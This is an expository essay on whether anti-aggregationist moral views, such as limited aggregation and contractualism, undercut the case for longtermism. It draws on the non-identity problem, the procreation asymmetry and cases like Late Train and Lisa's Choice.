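# Anti-aggregationist ethics and the case for prioritising the long-term future

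## The argument from large numbers and the moral views that limit adding

Longtermism is the view that in many important decisions, the best option, or the one we ought to choose, is the one that is best for the far future. Its defenders usually have in mind existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Their main argument is that far more people may live after us than are alive today, so even a slight change in humanity's chances of survival matters enormously.

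Many moral philosophers distrust arguments of that form. They think that no number of small benefits to some people can justify letting one person suffer a terrible harm, so they deny that we may always add up people's interests and choose the larger total. These views are called anti-aggregationist. Whether they undercut the case for longtermism depends on the details of both the view and the case.

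### How the longtermist argument runs

Most critics answer the version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

The argument from large numbers depends on the expected number of future people, which is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Going by the lifespans of other mammal species, humanity might last about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Small chances of very large populations can dominate the average. If the baseline is ten billion people per century for a million years, assigning a 50% chance to there being no future people only halves the average, while assigning a 1% chance to a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about a hundred.

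The estimated number of future lives would be much higher still if people settled other planets or if conscious beings could run on computers. These possibilities are more speculative, but Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to either, and they borrow rough scenarios from Newberry.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
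| Earth only, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenario to which one gives any credence tends to dominate the expected number of future people. A 0.01% credence that humanity settles the Milky Way without digital life contributes 10³² people. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and think the true figure must be substantially higher. So that their case doesn't depend entirely on speculation about space, they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds. Even the restricted estimate amounts to more than ten thousand future people for each person now alive. In *How to neglect the long term*,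 Wilkinson cites David Thorstad as disputing that the expected number is so large, but finds a reply by Chappell persuasive.

The next premise is a moral one, that all the consequences of an act matter, whenever they occur. As Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, when something happens makes no difference to its moral importance. This rules out pure time discounting, which gives wellbeing less weight merely because it occurs later. Wilkinson finds the premise in Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit. Combined with the population estimate, it implies that the far future outweighs the near future. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, compares this to an archery contest with a million arrows in which every shot counts the same, so the first hundred are very unlikely to earn more points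 than all the others.

This argument depends on our acts having lasting effects, and Greaves and MacAskill grant that the effects of some decisions fade. Their main exception is extinction. Extinction is permanent, and a species that survives its dangerous period can expect to last a very long time, so anything that changes the odds between those two outcomes has lasting effects. Even a tiny change can be equivalent to saving many lives. Suppose an act lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that is equivalent to saving a million people. With 10²⁴, it is equivalent to saving ten quadrillion.

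For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill take the distribution of bednets against malaria, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Here is what they think $100 buys, in expected lives, when someone spends it on the far future:

| Use of $100 | Restricted (10¹⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Main (10²⁴) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
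| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection is much less cost-effective than bednets, and pandemic prevention is slightly less so. Only AI safety is more cost-effective, and its figure is the least well supported of the three. It assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. Greaves and MacAskill concede that cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety are not based on hard quantitative evidence. However, a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity will fill the Solar System is enough to restore the low estimate, on which all three are more cost-effective than bednets.

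The term "astronomical stakes" refers to the very large total of expected future wellbeing that is said to depend on what we do now. Greaves and MacAskill reach this total by equating value with total welfare, at least initially, and multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives. The spending makes any single future life at most very slightly likelier or better, but the total is huge because they add up these slight improvements across at least 100 trillion separate people.

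### What is best and what we ought to do

Longtermism comes in two forms. Axiological longtermism is a thesis about value, that is, about which outcomes are better than others. Greaves and MacAskill state it as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as starting surprisingly late, say 100 years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career someone should take up.

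Deontic longtermism is the parallel thesis that, in those same decisions, one *ought* to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does most of its good there. Both theses concern what it makes sense to choose given the evidence at the time, regardless of how things turn out.

The deontic claim does not follow from the axiological one. Most people think it permissible, sometimes even required, to do less than the best, for instance when doing the best would mean breaking a promise or making a crushing sacrifice. Heikkinen points out that someone might also reject the axiological claim and still arrive at something like the deontic one, from a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements. Greaves and MacAskill get from the axiological claim to the deontic one by further arguing that stakes this high create a duty. But they consider the axiological claim more important,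 and it could survive if that further argument failed.

Anti-aggregationism can be axiological or deontic. An axiological anti-aggregationist thinks that a million headaches are not worse than one death. A deontic anti-aggregationist can accept that the headaches are worse in total but still hold that we ought to prevent the death. Most of the dispute with longtermism concerns the deontic kind, which challenges only the inference from how good or bad outcomes are to what we ought to do.

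### Claims, and a late train

Anti-aggregationists usually talk about claims, which many writers call complaints. A claim is a person's moral case for being helped or spared, based on what is at stake for that person. You have a claim in a decision if you would be better off under one option than another, and the more your wellbeing depends on the choice, the stronger your claim is. Claims compete when no option satisfies all of them. Applying this to people in the far future takes an extra assumption, because acts that shape the far future also change who comes to exist (the non-identity problem).

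Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sorts the views with a case called Late Train. A bystander sees a large driverless train heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. The bystander can pull a lever that works as a remote brake. Pulling it will make every passenger somewhat late, and leaving it alone will kill the man. How many passengers would there have to be before it was right to let the train run on? (Set aside knock-on effects, such as an economy that collapses because half the country has missed work. The only costs are the delays themselves.)

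Full aggregation is the view that claims can always be summed, so enough small ones outweigh any large one. Someone who holds it must accept that, for some number of passengers, the bystander should let the man die to spare them from being late. As an illustration, if his claim has a strength of 100 and each passenger's has a strength of 0.01, their claims outweigh his once there are more than 10,000 passengers. A full aggregationist can argue that lateness matters far less than this, so that the number required is in the billions or higher, but cannot deny that there is such a number.

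Non-aggregation is the view that one may only compare claims in pairs, one person's against another's. The bystander compares the man's claim with each passenger's in turn, and the man's is stronger each time. So the bystander must pull the lever, however many passengers there are.

Most people want that verdict in Late Train, but the same reasoning is less welcome in other cases. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia. Death is worse than quadriplegia in each pairwise comparison, so a strict non-aggregationist saves the one, and would do so even if the alternative were saving ten thousand. Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is meant to keep the verdict in Late Train while allowing us to save the ten here. On this view, one may sum claims against a stronger claim only if each is "relevant", meaning serious enough compared with the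 stronger claim. Quadriplegia is relevant to death, so the ten can outweigh the one, but no number of late passengers can, because lateness is not relevant to death.

The best-known rule of this kind is Aggregate Relevant Claims, from *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014). One discards every irrelevant claim, weights the rest by strength, and picks the option that satisfies the greatest sum. If the man's claim stays at 100 and each of the ten cases of quadriplegia counts for 70, the ten total 700 and win. Adding a million late passengers to either side changes nothing, because their claims count for zero.

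The result then depends on which claims count as relevant. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, counts a person's claim if and only if one could sympathise with that person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. On Curran's account, this test rests on an ordinary idea about self-concern, that morality allows each of us to care somewhat more about our own life than about a stranger's. This is why nobody has to die to save someone else. But the allowance is limited, since it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. For the same reason, someone with a sore throat should not press that claim against a dying person. The test is clear in extreme cases but much less clear about a lost finger or a year of bad back pain, and people who accept it can disagree about those.

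### Why anyone would limit adding

One reason is the separateness of persons, an idea that Curran traces to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. When someone has a painful operation to avoid a worse illness later, the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit, so it makes sense for them to add the two together. But when a train is late, each passenger loses only a few minutes, and nobody suffers the total delay. The objection is that treating the delays as one enormous harm to weigh against the man's death means imagining a being who suffers them all, and no such being exists. A full aggregationist can answer that comparing totals doesn't commit anyone to such a being. The objection is also awkward for limited aggregationists, since nobody suffers ten quadriplegias either. If the objection works at full strength, it supports non-aggregation, and those who want to count the ten need a further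 reason for treating them differently from the passengers.

Respect for the person with most to lose may supply a rationale for limited aggregation. Suppose a bystander could stop a train before it kills a man on the track, but lets him die because stopping would make the passengers late for dinner. Giving the man that explanation would insult him however many passengers there were. Frances Kamm argued on such grounds that weighing trivial claims against a grave one fails to take seriously what is at stake for the person facing it. It would not obviously insult him to hear that the bystander was instead saving ten others from quadriplegia. Respect therefore fits limited aggregation better than the separateness of persons does, though it leaves more to judgment. Defenders of the appeal to respect disagree about whether the bystander must ignore the passengers' delays entirely or may consider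 them so long as they form no part of the reason for letting the man die.

Heikkinen thinks limited aggregation has considerable support among philosophers, but grants that it runs into severe problems in cases that involve risk or repeated choices. Decisions about the far future involve a great deal of risk, so those problems are hard to set aside here.

### Contractualism

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, has shaped this debate more than any other moral theory. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The underlying idea is that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran identifies two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable rejection.

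The individualist restriction limits adding. Each person can reject a principle only for reasons of their own, and those reasons are compared pair by pair. A hundred people with headaches therefore cannot pool their complaints against one person who will otherwise die. Each headache is compared with the death separately, and the death outweighs it every time.

Under the personal-reasons restriction, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them. They cannot reject it because it would lower total wellbeing or spread wellbeing less evenly, since those are impersonal considerations. The restriction matters a good deal for longtermism, even though it is not about adding as such. Someone who tells a contractualist that a policy is worth ten quadrillion lives in expectation has not yet given a reason that counts. They must break the number down into complaints that particular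 people could make, and then assess the strength of each.

Writers disagree about how to classify Scanlon's view. Curran treats contractualism as a fully non-aggregative theory, while Heikkinen lists Scanlon's 1998 book among the partially aggregative ones. Even on Curran's reading, contractualists may save the larger group when everyone's claim is equally strong. The individualist restriction rules out combining many weaker claims to outweigh a stronger one.

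### Claims under risk

In Late Train, the bystander knows what will happen to each person. People making choices about the far future never know this, and there are two ways of working out someone's claim when the outcome is uncertain.

We measure an ex ante claim by how much an act changes an identified person's expected wellbeing, as judged before anyone knows the outcome. A person is identified if we can pick them out in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as by name or number. An ex post claim belongs to whoever would end up harmed, such as "the one who dies if we do nothing", who may be a different person in each possible outcome. We discount an ex post claim by how unlikely the act is to make the difference.

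Curran's case Side Effects shows how the two differ. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Exactly one of them will die without treatment, and no one can find out who. A pill would remove the risk for everybody, but it causes nausea bad enough that no one would take it just to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death.

The case can be described accurately either ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, each of the million people expects to be worse off with the pill, so there are a million claims against handing it out and none in favour. Ex post, withholding the pill gives one person a complaint of certain death, while handing it out gives a million people a complaint of nausea.

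Someone who accepts full aggregation needn't choose between ex ante and ex post claims. Let *d* be the loss from dying and *n* the loss from nausea. The case stipulates that *n* is greater than *d* divided by a million, so the nausea of a million people is a greater total loss than one death. A full aggregationist therefore withholds the pill whichever way the claims are described. An anti-aggregationist's answer depends on which kind of claim counts. Ex ante, no one has a claim to the pill, so the million go without. Ex post, there is one claim to life against a great many claims to be spared nausea, none of which is relevant to it, so everyone gets the pill.

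Ex post claims are discounted when it is uncertain how many people will die. Curran also describes a variant of Side Effects in which each of the million runs an independent one-in-a-million risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the actual number could be zero or several. The chance of at least one death is about 63%, of at least two about 26% and of at least three about 8%. So the ex post claims belong to "the first person to die", with a discount of 37%, to "the second", with a discount of 74%, and so on, with later claims discounted almost to nothing. Together the claims still amount to one expected death. But the strongest claim, which is the one that counts for someone who compares claims one at a time, is weaker than the single claim in the original case.

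## Whether people who do not yet exist can have claims

We can easily see what the man on the track in Late Train stands to lose, but it is harder to say what is at stake for somebody who might be born in 2300, because our choice may also determine whether that person is ever born.

Future people fall into three groups. Some will exist whatever we do, such as a baby due next month. Others have identities that depend on our choice. For example, Lisbon will presumably have inhabitants in 2300 under either of two energy policies, but they will be different people under each. The third group may never exist, because under one of our options nobody would live in their place. If humanity dies out this century, everyone who would have lived afterwards belongs to this group.

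Contractualists can easily give claims to people who will exist whatever we do. Scanlon thinks we owe justification to everyone who has existed, exists now or will actually exist. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, points out that Scanlon's theory doesn't require people to cooperate for mutual advantage or have equal power over each other. We owe justification to a severely disabled homeless man who can do nothing for us in return, and we owe it to people born long after our deaths for the same reason. Future people also don't need anyone to speak for them, because contractualists ask only what people *could* reasonably reject, even when those people are alive now.

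But hardly anyone in the far future belongs to this group. As Meijers puts it, future people are mostly possible people.

### The non-identity problem

Who someone is depends, at least in part, on the particular egg and sperm they came from. Derek Parfit inferred that if your parents had conceived more than a month earlier or later, you would never have existed. Even going for a walk can change when a couple conceives. Large policies also change who meets whom, so after a few generations the populations under two different policies will have no members in common. This leads to the non-identity problem, which Parfit and Thomas Schwartz described in the 1970s.

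Parfit's best-known example is Depletion. A community must choose whether to use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under conservation, and then much lower for many centuries. People in those later centuries will still have lives worth living. Intuitively, the community ought to conserve.

It is hard to identify any future person who would have a complaint against depletion. Suppose that the people of 2500 would have a wellbeing of 80 under conservation, while a different set of people would have a wellbeing of 40 under depletion. The people at 40 would not have existed under conservation, so depletion does not make them worse off. The people at 80 would never exist under depletion, so they could not complain about it. Meanwhile, people alive today have a small claim to the slightly better lives that depletion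 would give them. If only claims matter, their claims are unopposed, and the community should choose depletion.

This difficulty is independent of limits on adding, since even a limited aggregationist who is willing to sum serious claims finds none here. Someone who cares about total wellbeing, by contrast, can compare 80 with 40. But Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that if all our reasons are reasons to bring about the best state of affairs, we can say that depletion is worse, but we cannot explain the intuition that the community wrongs the people who have to live with it. They think that explaining this takes a theory on which each person matters regardless of outcomes. Anyone who agrees still has to say what those people's complaint is.

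### Complaints from a standpoint

When contractualists assess a principle, they rarely know which particular people it will affect. Scanlon therefore has them consider "generic reasons", the reasons anyone would have in a given situation. We don't need to know a patient's name to see why patients would object to doctors who lie. In 2021 Scanlon suggested extending this idea to the non-identity problem. People who live in very bad conditions because of an earlier policy might object to it "in virtue of being in a certain position", even though they would not have existed without it. Scanlon admitted that he had no worked-out view of the matter.

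Rahul Kumar has argued, in a series of papers since "Who Can Be Wronged?" (2003), that what we owe to someone depends on what type of person they are and how they stand in relation to us. Employers owe certain things to employees in general, and an employer wrongs any employee who doesn't get them. Similarly, future people, considered as a type, have reason to reject a community's depletion of its resources, because future people do worse under it. Everyone in the depleted world belongs to that type, so the community wrongs each of them. Kumar insists on the word "wrong" because an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off.

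Katz separates this strategy into two steps. Contractualists first get around the non-identity problem by stating their principles in terms of types, and then solve it by holding that a breach wrongs a particular person. If both steps work, future people have claims about their quality of life with the same standing as anyone else's. They still have no claim to be created, because if nobody is born, nobody of the relevant type has gone without anything.

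Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, argues that the two steps do not fit together. On one reading of Kumar, the type itself has the reason to object. But reasons belong to people. If a particular employee wanted something quite different from what employees usually want, respecting that employee would mean listening to them and ignoring the generalisation. On the other reading, the particular person has the reason, but it concerns how their type fares. This conflicts with the personal-reasons restriction, which requires people to object on their own behalf.

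To illustrate the conflict, Martin describes a choice between two treatment programmes for a rare and painful disease. Treatment A works better, while treatment B is cheaper and leaves more money for other health needs. Each treatment suits only patients with certain medical characteristics, so the two programmes would treat different people. "Future patients" do better under A, so by Kumar's reasoning the patients treated under B could complain that we chose B. But the label "future patient" hides what matters most to them, which is that only B would have treated them at all.

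Kumar can appeal to uncertainty. If sick people don't yet know which treatment would suit them, "future patient" describes their situation well, and they have a reason to object to B because it puts them at higher risk of going without effective treatment. Martin accepts this but thinks that Depletion is different, because there is no one who, for all we know, might end up in either the depleted world or the conserved one. That seems right, so Kumar's defenders still need to explain why a comparison between two different people should count as either person's own complaint. However, Martin criticises only complaints that involve such a comparison. A person might instead complain about how bad their life is, whatever the alternative was.

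### Whoever fills the role

In the 2007 paper "Voices From Another World", the MIT philosopher Caspar Hare takes an approach related to Kumar's. Hare holds that it can matter how things would have gone for whoever would have had your place, even if that person never exists.

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes Hiroko, who plans to have a child but has an infection that would cause any child she conceives now to be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a sighted child instead. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers a person's wellbeing. The sighted child would be a different child, so waiting does not benefit the one she would have had now. But "Hiroko's next child" can refer either to a particular child or to whoever fills that role. In the second sense, Hiroko's next child does better if she waits, and "the people of 2500" do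 better if we conserve resources.

Hare thus offers a reason to care about the quality of future lives. Unlike Kumar, as Martin notes, Hare does not hold that Hiroko wrongs the particular child she has if she goes ahead, so he avoids giving the child a complaint that the child doesn't really have. But Hiroko's duty is then no longer owed to any actual person, and someone who decides by comparing individual claims may not know where to place it. Hare's view also gives no one a claim to be created, because if Hiroko never has another child, there is no next child for whom things go badly.

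### Objecting to the life one has

Finneron-Burns thinks Kumar is broadly right but has overlooked an objection. If a standpoint is a cluster of interests, why shouldn't it include an interest in existing? People in the depleted world would then have a strong reason to accept the policy that produced them, and possible people could object to anything that prevented them from existing.

Finneron-Burns replies, first, that nobody occupies the standpoint of not existing. Second, a person must exist to have any interests, so never existing is not contrary to anyone's interests. Third, if people could reject a principle for preventing their existence, someone could reject every principle. Depletion and conservation would each prevent different people from existing, and even taking a walk might turn out to be wrong. Finneron-Burns concedes that this third point, taken alone, could be an argument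 against contractualism. Martin, who rejects the appeal to types, finds the case against an interest in existing convincing and also cites it from the book *What we owe to future people* (Finneron-Burns 2024), which has the same title as the thesis.

Once existence is set aside, people in the depleted world can object to the conditions they live in. They lack the resources for a decent life, and anyone in their position would have reason to want those resources. They can object even though they owe their lives to the policy, because on Scanlon's theory people can reasonably reject a principle that benefits them. For example, someone who would profit from owning slaves can reject slavery because it is unfair. The community also cannot say that it used up the resources for these people's sake, since it did not know who they would be and acted for its own gain. A stronger complaint could still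 outweigh theirs, for instance if people today could not live decently without using up the resources.

This complaint avoids Martin's main criticism because it concerns what someone's own life is like, without comparing it to a different person's. But it only covers hardship. Suppose 50 is enough for a decent life, and conservation would give people 80 while depletion would give different people 70. The people at 70 would have everything they need, so it's hard to see what they could complain about. This account therefore gives little support to efforts to make good future lives even better.

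Finneron-Burns also seems to move too quickly in saying that, even if existing did count as a benefit, it would be enough for people in the depleted world to have some reason to object. Elsewhere in the thesis, having a reason is not enough, because contractualists must weigh it against competing reasons. The slavery example works because slavery is unfair to someone, but a shortage of resources is not obviously unfair in the same way.

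On this account, merely possible people have no claims at all, including any claim to be created, which is why Finneron-Burns treats the wrongness of human extinction as a separate question.

### The procreation asymmetry

Many people think it would be wrong to have a child certain to suffer terribly throughout life, but that nobody has to have a child just because the child would be happy. This pair of views is called the procreation asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the philosopher Jan Narveson described us as in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people".

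Claims seem to explain the asymmetry. If a couple knowingly have a miserable child, that child can complain of having been created, but if they decide against having a happy child, nobody exists to complain.

For this to work, the miserable child's complaint must be that their life is bad in itself, not that they would have been better off otherwise, since otherwise they would not have existed. The explanation also assumes that only people who exist in an outcome can complain about it, which causes a problem. McMahan sets the asymmetry beside another common intuition, that if someone is going to come into existence anyway, we have a strong reason to make sure it is a better-off person rather than a different, worse-off one. The sighted child Hiroko never has cannot complain, and neither can the happy child the couple never have. So if the lack of anyone to complain excuses the couple, it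 seems to excuse Hiroko too. It would also excuse depletion, as long as the lives it produced contained no hardship serious enough to complain of.

Mogensen points out another awkward consequence. If humanity continues, some people will inevitably have lives that are not worth living, for instance because of a terrible genetic disease. If we have a duty not to create these lives, and the far more numerous good lives don't count in favour of having children, we ought to stop having children, or at least have far fewer. People who want children would have a competing claim, but one person's wish for a child hardly seems as serious as another's lifetime of agony.

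### When the better future is optional

Mogensen has a way to keep the asymmetry without this result. He first argues that Hiroko is not obliged to wait, though he accepts that waiting would be better. He argues for this by changing the options she faces.

| Hiroko's options | What most people would accept |
| --- | --- |
| A blind child now, or no child | She may have the blind child |
| A sighted child now, or no child | She may have no child |
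| A blind child now, or a sighted child in a year | Disputed |

Hiroko may have a blind child if the alternative is no child, and she may have no child if the alternative is a sighted one. Why, then, couldn't she have a blind child if the alternative is a sighted one? One answer is that giving up motherhood is too much to ask, whereas waiting a year is not. But even if Hiroko would be just as happy without children, it still seems fine for her to have a blind child rather than none.

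Mogensen intends this argument to put the burden of proof on those who say that Hiroko must wait, and doubts that they can meet it. Mogensen does not present it as a proof, because permissibility doesn't always carry over from one pair of options to the next. For example, you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to risk your life saving someone. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of risking your life to save someone. But you may not break your promise in order to stay at home playing video games.

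Hare's roles suggest how people who do not yet exist might have claims. When Hiroko chooses between a blind child now and a sighted child later, she will have a next child either way, and we can ask how well off that child will be. In the other two choices, one option leaves the role empty. This difference fits the common intuition about each of the three choices, but the argument depends on treating the interests of a role as somebody's reasons, and Martin questions whether the interests of a type can be treated that way.

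Mogensen also uses the lunch example to introduce a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The chance to save a life at great risk to yourself has a lot of justifying strength, enough to excuse a broken promise, but little requiring strength. Mogensen proposes that the goodness of a new life gives us a reason to create it that has only justifying strength, while the badness of a miserable life gives us a reason against creating it that has requiring strength as well. On this view, a couple may have a happy child even if this makes other people somewhat worse off, but they don't have to. The good lives that people will have can also justify letting the human race continue despite the miserable ones.

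If that is right, axiological longtermism could be true and deontic longtermism false, at least for attempts to raise the average wellbeing of future people. It would be better to create the happier population, but we would not be obliged to. The obvious objection is that the stakes in the far future are much larger than in Hiroko's decision. Mogensen replies that if she may decline to wait once, she may do so every time she faces the same choice, and may resolve in advance to do so. The total loss then grows without limit and still creates no obligation. This reply is less secure than the rest of the argument, because someone who thinks the size of the stakes matters can deny that a plan covering a million births is relevantly like a decision about one.

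Mogensen also thinks that the case of the blind child makes an obligation look more plausible than it usually is. Many people feel that Hiroko should wait because blindness falls short of some standard of normal health. They would not feel this if waiting allowed her to have a child with unusually sharp senses. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their lives will be more like sharpening the senses than preventing blindness. An obligation to produce the happier population is therefore least convincing in the cases that longtermists are likely to face.

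### A minute chance of existing

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes a different argument about possible people (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity). The paper measures claims ex ante, by how much each person stands to gain in expectation. Any given future person has only an infinitesimal chance of ever existing, so their expected gain from what we do is almost zero. Their claims are therefore negligible compared with those of very poor people today, whom we can help a great deal and with high confidence. Rethink Priorities thinks this holds even if future people matter just as much as present people.

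Suppose there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the restricted estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, drawn from a pool of 10³⁰ possible people (a number invented for illustration) who are all equally likely to exist. Each possible person then has a one in ten quadrillion chance of existing. This changes nothing for a full aggregationist, because 10³⁰ claims of that size still add up to 10¹⁴ lives. But for someone who compares claims one at a time, even the strongest claim in the pool is close to zero.

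Taken at face value, the argument rules out too many complaints. If a company buries toxic waste that is certain to leak in 200 years and poison the town above it, the argument implies that none of the town's possible inhabitants has a complaint worth mentioning, because each has almost no chance of existing. Yet real people will almost certainly fall ill, and surely the company has to be able to justify itself to them.

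Giving claims to whoever comes to exist removes this discount. Whoever lives in the town when the waste leaks is certain to be poisoned, and it no longer matters how unlikely it was that this particular person would live there. Kumar's types and Hare's roles both let us describe the claim this way. So does Finneron-Burns's approach, since being poisoned is a bad condition to live in.

Assigning claims to "whoever comes to exist" does not give claims to people who are never born. Rethink Priorities treats a possible person's claim to be created as real but tiny, while on the other accounts there is no such claim. The claims of whoever does come to exist are still discounted for how unlikely our efforts are to succeed. If a project has a one in 100 million chance of improving life in 2300, it gives whoever is alive then a one in 100 million chance of a better life, and their claim is correspondingly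 weak.

Some philosophers think that future people have a lower moral status than we do. Floris (2026) argues that this view is incompatible with strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, but compatible with the more moderate view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Curran makes the opposite assumption, that future people can make the same sorts of complaint about their wellbeing as people alive now, whether or not our choices affect who they are. Curran also assumes that the number of future people stays fixed, which sets aside any claim to be created. Future people's claims to our help are still weak on this view, because a typical long-term project improves each person's prospects only very slightly. A patient who will die without treatment has far more to lose, so someone who compares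 claims one at a time will help the patient, even if everyone born in the next million years also has a claim.

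## When future and present people have equally serious claims

Would limits on adding still favour Curran's patient if long-term projects were certain to work?

Suppose a hospital has only enough money either to treat a patient who will otherwise die this week or to seal an underground store of poison gas that will otherwise leak in a thousand years and kill a million people. Both the treatment and the seal are certain to work. The same people will be alive in a thousand years whichever option the hospital chooses, so the leak would make each victim worse off.

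Full and limited aggregationists would both seal the store. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) sets out Voorhoeve's rule, on which a person's claim is stronger the more help would raise their wellbeing and the worse off they would be without it. It doesn't matter when the person lives. If each of the million stands to lose as much as the patient and would be left just as badly off, their claims are as strong as the patient's. Claims of equal strength are always relevant to each other, so the million claims can be added together. If each death counts for 100, they total 100 million, against 100 for the patient.

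The hospital should not treat the patient even if the gas would kill only two future people. But if two patients were dying now and the gas would kill one person a thousand years from now, the hospital should treat the patients. Limited aggregation therefore gives present people no priority just for being present. The verdict in Late Train was different because each passenger stood to lose only a little time.

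Contractualists can reach the same verdict without adding claims together, and Curran suggests that they may even have to reach it. Scanlon argues that one person on each side would make a tie. If a second person joined one side and this made no difference, that person could complain, as an individual, that we had given their life no weight.

Heikkinen assumes that anti-aggregationists are neutral about time. Someone could instead discount later deaths, but then the discount, rather than anti-aggregationism, would justify saving the patient. Curran does not count distance in time against future people either, and exempts acts that are very likely to affect the far future, such as leaving money in trust.

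### Lisa's Choice

Even a project that is certain to work may do very little for each person. In Heikkinen's main example, Lisa has to allocate a million dollars that a will reserves for medical treatment in the United States. She can either save one person's life now or set up a foundation that treats minor ailments. With careful investment, the foundation will run for hundreds of years and help at least a million people.

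Full aggregationists favour the foundation, assuming that a million minor ailments outweigh a death. Anti-aggregationists would save the one person. For limited aggregationists, the ailments are as irrelevant as the delays in Late Train, and would remain so even if the foundation ran for a million years.

Lisa's case favours present people because of the size of the benefits, not their timing. Heikkinen accepts that if the foundation could treat serious illnesses instead, a limited aggregationist might tell Lisa to set it up. We could build this into deontic longtermism by requiring future people's claims to be close enough in strength to the strongest claims of people alive now. By the same reasoning, if Lisa could either treat a million sore throats today or save one life in 2500, limited aggregation would favour the person in 2500.

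A longtermist might object that the terms of the will make this an odd test, since the standard case for longtermism involves a donor who is free to support any cause. Heikkinen replies that other long-term projects have the same structure, such as promoting good values and improving people's reasoning. Curran gives the further example of bringing progress forward. If living standards tend to rise, funding research or literacy now might give everyone in later centuries the living standards that people would otherwise have had five years later. We can be fairly confident of such an effect, and the total gain might be enormous. But each person would be only slightly better off, so none has much of a claim.

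Heikkinen doubts that many real projects would pass the amended test. Nearly all the projects longtermists have suggested offer either small, reliable benefits or large, very unlikely ones. This generalisation covers only the projects suggested so far, and Heikkinen allows that further research could overturn it.

### Is existing a moderate benefit?

Preventing extinction seems to benefit future people much more than relief from a minor ailment would, but Heikkinen suggests that being brought into existence benefits a person less than escaping extreme poverty. Humanity's survival would then resemble Lisa's foundation, because it reliably produces a huge number of moderate benefits. Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and their claims are of the ordinary kind. Those who accept the procreation asymmetry will say that existing is no benefit at all, but Heikkinen points out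 that this leaves longtermists with even weaker reasons to keep humanity going.

Heikkinen finds the suggestion plausible but doesn't argue for it at length. Even if it is right and existing is the smaller benefit, that is enough only for a strict non-aggregationist. A limited aggregationist must also think existing is so much smaller a benefit that claims to exist are irrelevant, as lateness is irrelevant when compared with death but quadriplegia is not. If escaping extreme poverty counts for 60 and existing for 40, the claims to exist are probably relevant, and 10¹⁴ of them will outweigh the claims of everybody who is poor today. The comparison with Lisa's foundation works only if existing is a minor benefit, but Heikkinen calls it a moderate one.

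Others will say that a whole life is as large a benefit as anyone can receive. Saving a 40-year-old might give them another 40 years, whereas a newly created person might get 80. On this view, preventing extinction is like sealing the gas store, because each future person has a claim as strong as anyone's. Setting risk aside, a limited aggregationist will then reach much the same conclusion as a longtermist.

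Hardly anyone would accept what this position implies. If a whole life is a larger benefit than half of one, a strict non-aggregationist who looks only at the size of benefits must create a new person rather than save the 40-year-old, and so must a limited aggregationist.

The other half of Voorhoeve's rule, which gives extra strength to the claims of people who are badly off, is hard to apply to somebody who never exists. If we set their wellbeing at zero, they count as worse off than a very poor person whose life is just worth living, which seems absurd. If we say that they have no level of wellbeing, we can't use the rule to work out how strong their claim is. Voorhoeve's sympathy test is no easier to apply. I may keep my own life rather than give it up to rescue a stranger from poverty because I would otherwise die, but somebody who is never created doesn't die.

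Voorhoeve's rule seems designed for people who exist whatever we do. Whether preventing extinction is more like Lisa's foundation or the gas store therefore depends on what we think about creating people, and limits on aggregating claims can't settle that.

### Taurek's medicine and Lübbe's lottery

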